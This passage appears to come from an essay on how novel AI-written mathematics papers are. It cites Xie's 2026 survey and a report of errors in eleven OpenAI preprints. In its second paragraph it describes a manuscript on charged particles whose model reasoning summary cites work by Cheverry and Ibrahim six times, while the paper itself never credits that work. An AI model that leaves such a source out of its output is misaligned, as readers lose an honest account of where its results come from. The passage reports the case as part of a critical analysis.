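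In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new ideas in 38 of the 372 groups, chosen because their problems were prominent. Xie relied on AI readings of the papers and did not check the proofs, so the judgements are provisional. Xie labels most of the main devices as new or as new combinations of established tools. One paper shows how a forced fluid could carry out any computation. Its method, like that of the Navier–Stokes proof, is to choose a flow and calculate the force it needs, and Xie rates the paper as only incremental. Xie found no new theory comparable to the major frameworks of modern mathematics. This fits Abouzaid's complaint, and the machine's entry for new frameworks in Shalyt and colleagues' table remains empty.

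Xie also found uncredited uses of earlier work in the papers. One manuscript, on the motion of charged particles, uses a device related to earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The summary of the model's reasoning cites that work six times, but the paper never mentions it. The borrowing was explicit in the reasoning, so a reader with access to the summary can give the credit that the paper omits. For most of the 722 manuscripts, readers have no such summary.

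The mistakes may tell us as much about understanding as the successes do. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's own review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. Human mathematicians often make mistakes like these, because they see roughly why a theorem is true before they get every step right. If a model were only stringing together plausible sentences, a wrong step would usually make the whole argument fail. But the conclusions may have survived partly because of the skill of whoever repaired the proofs. OpenAI also chose which papers to release, so we would need to know how the unpublished attempts failed.
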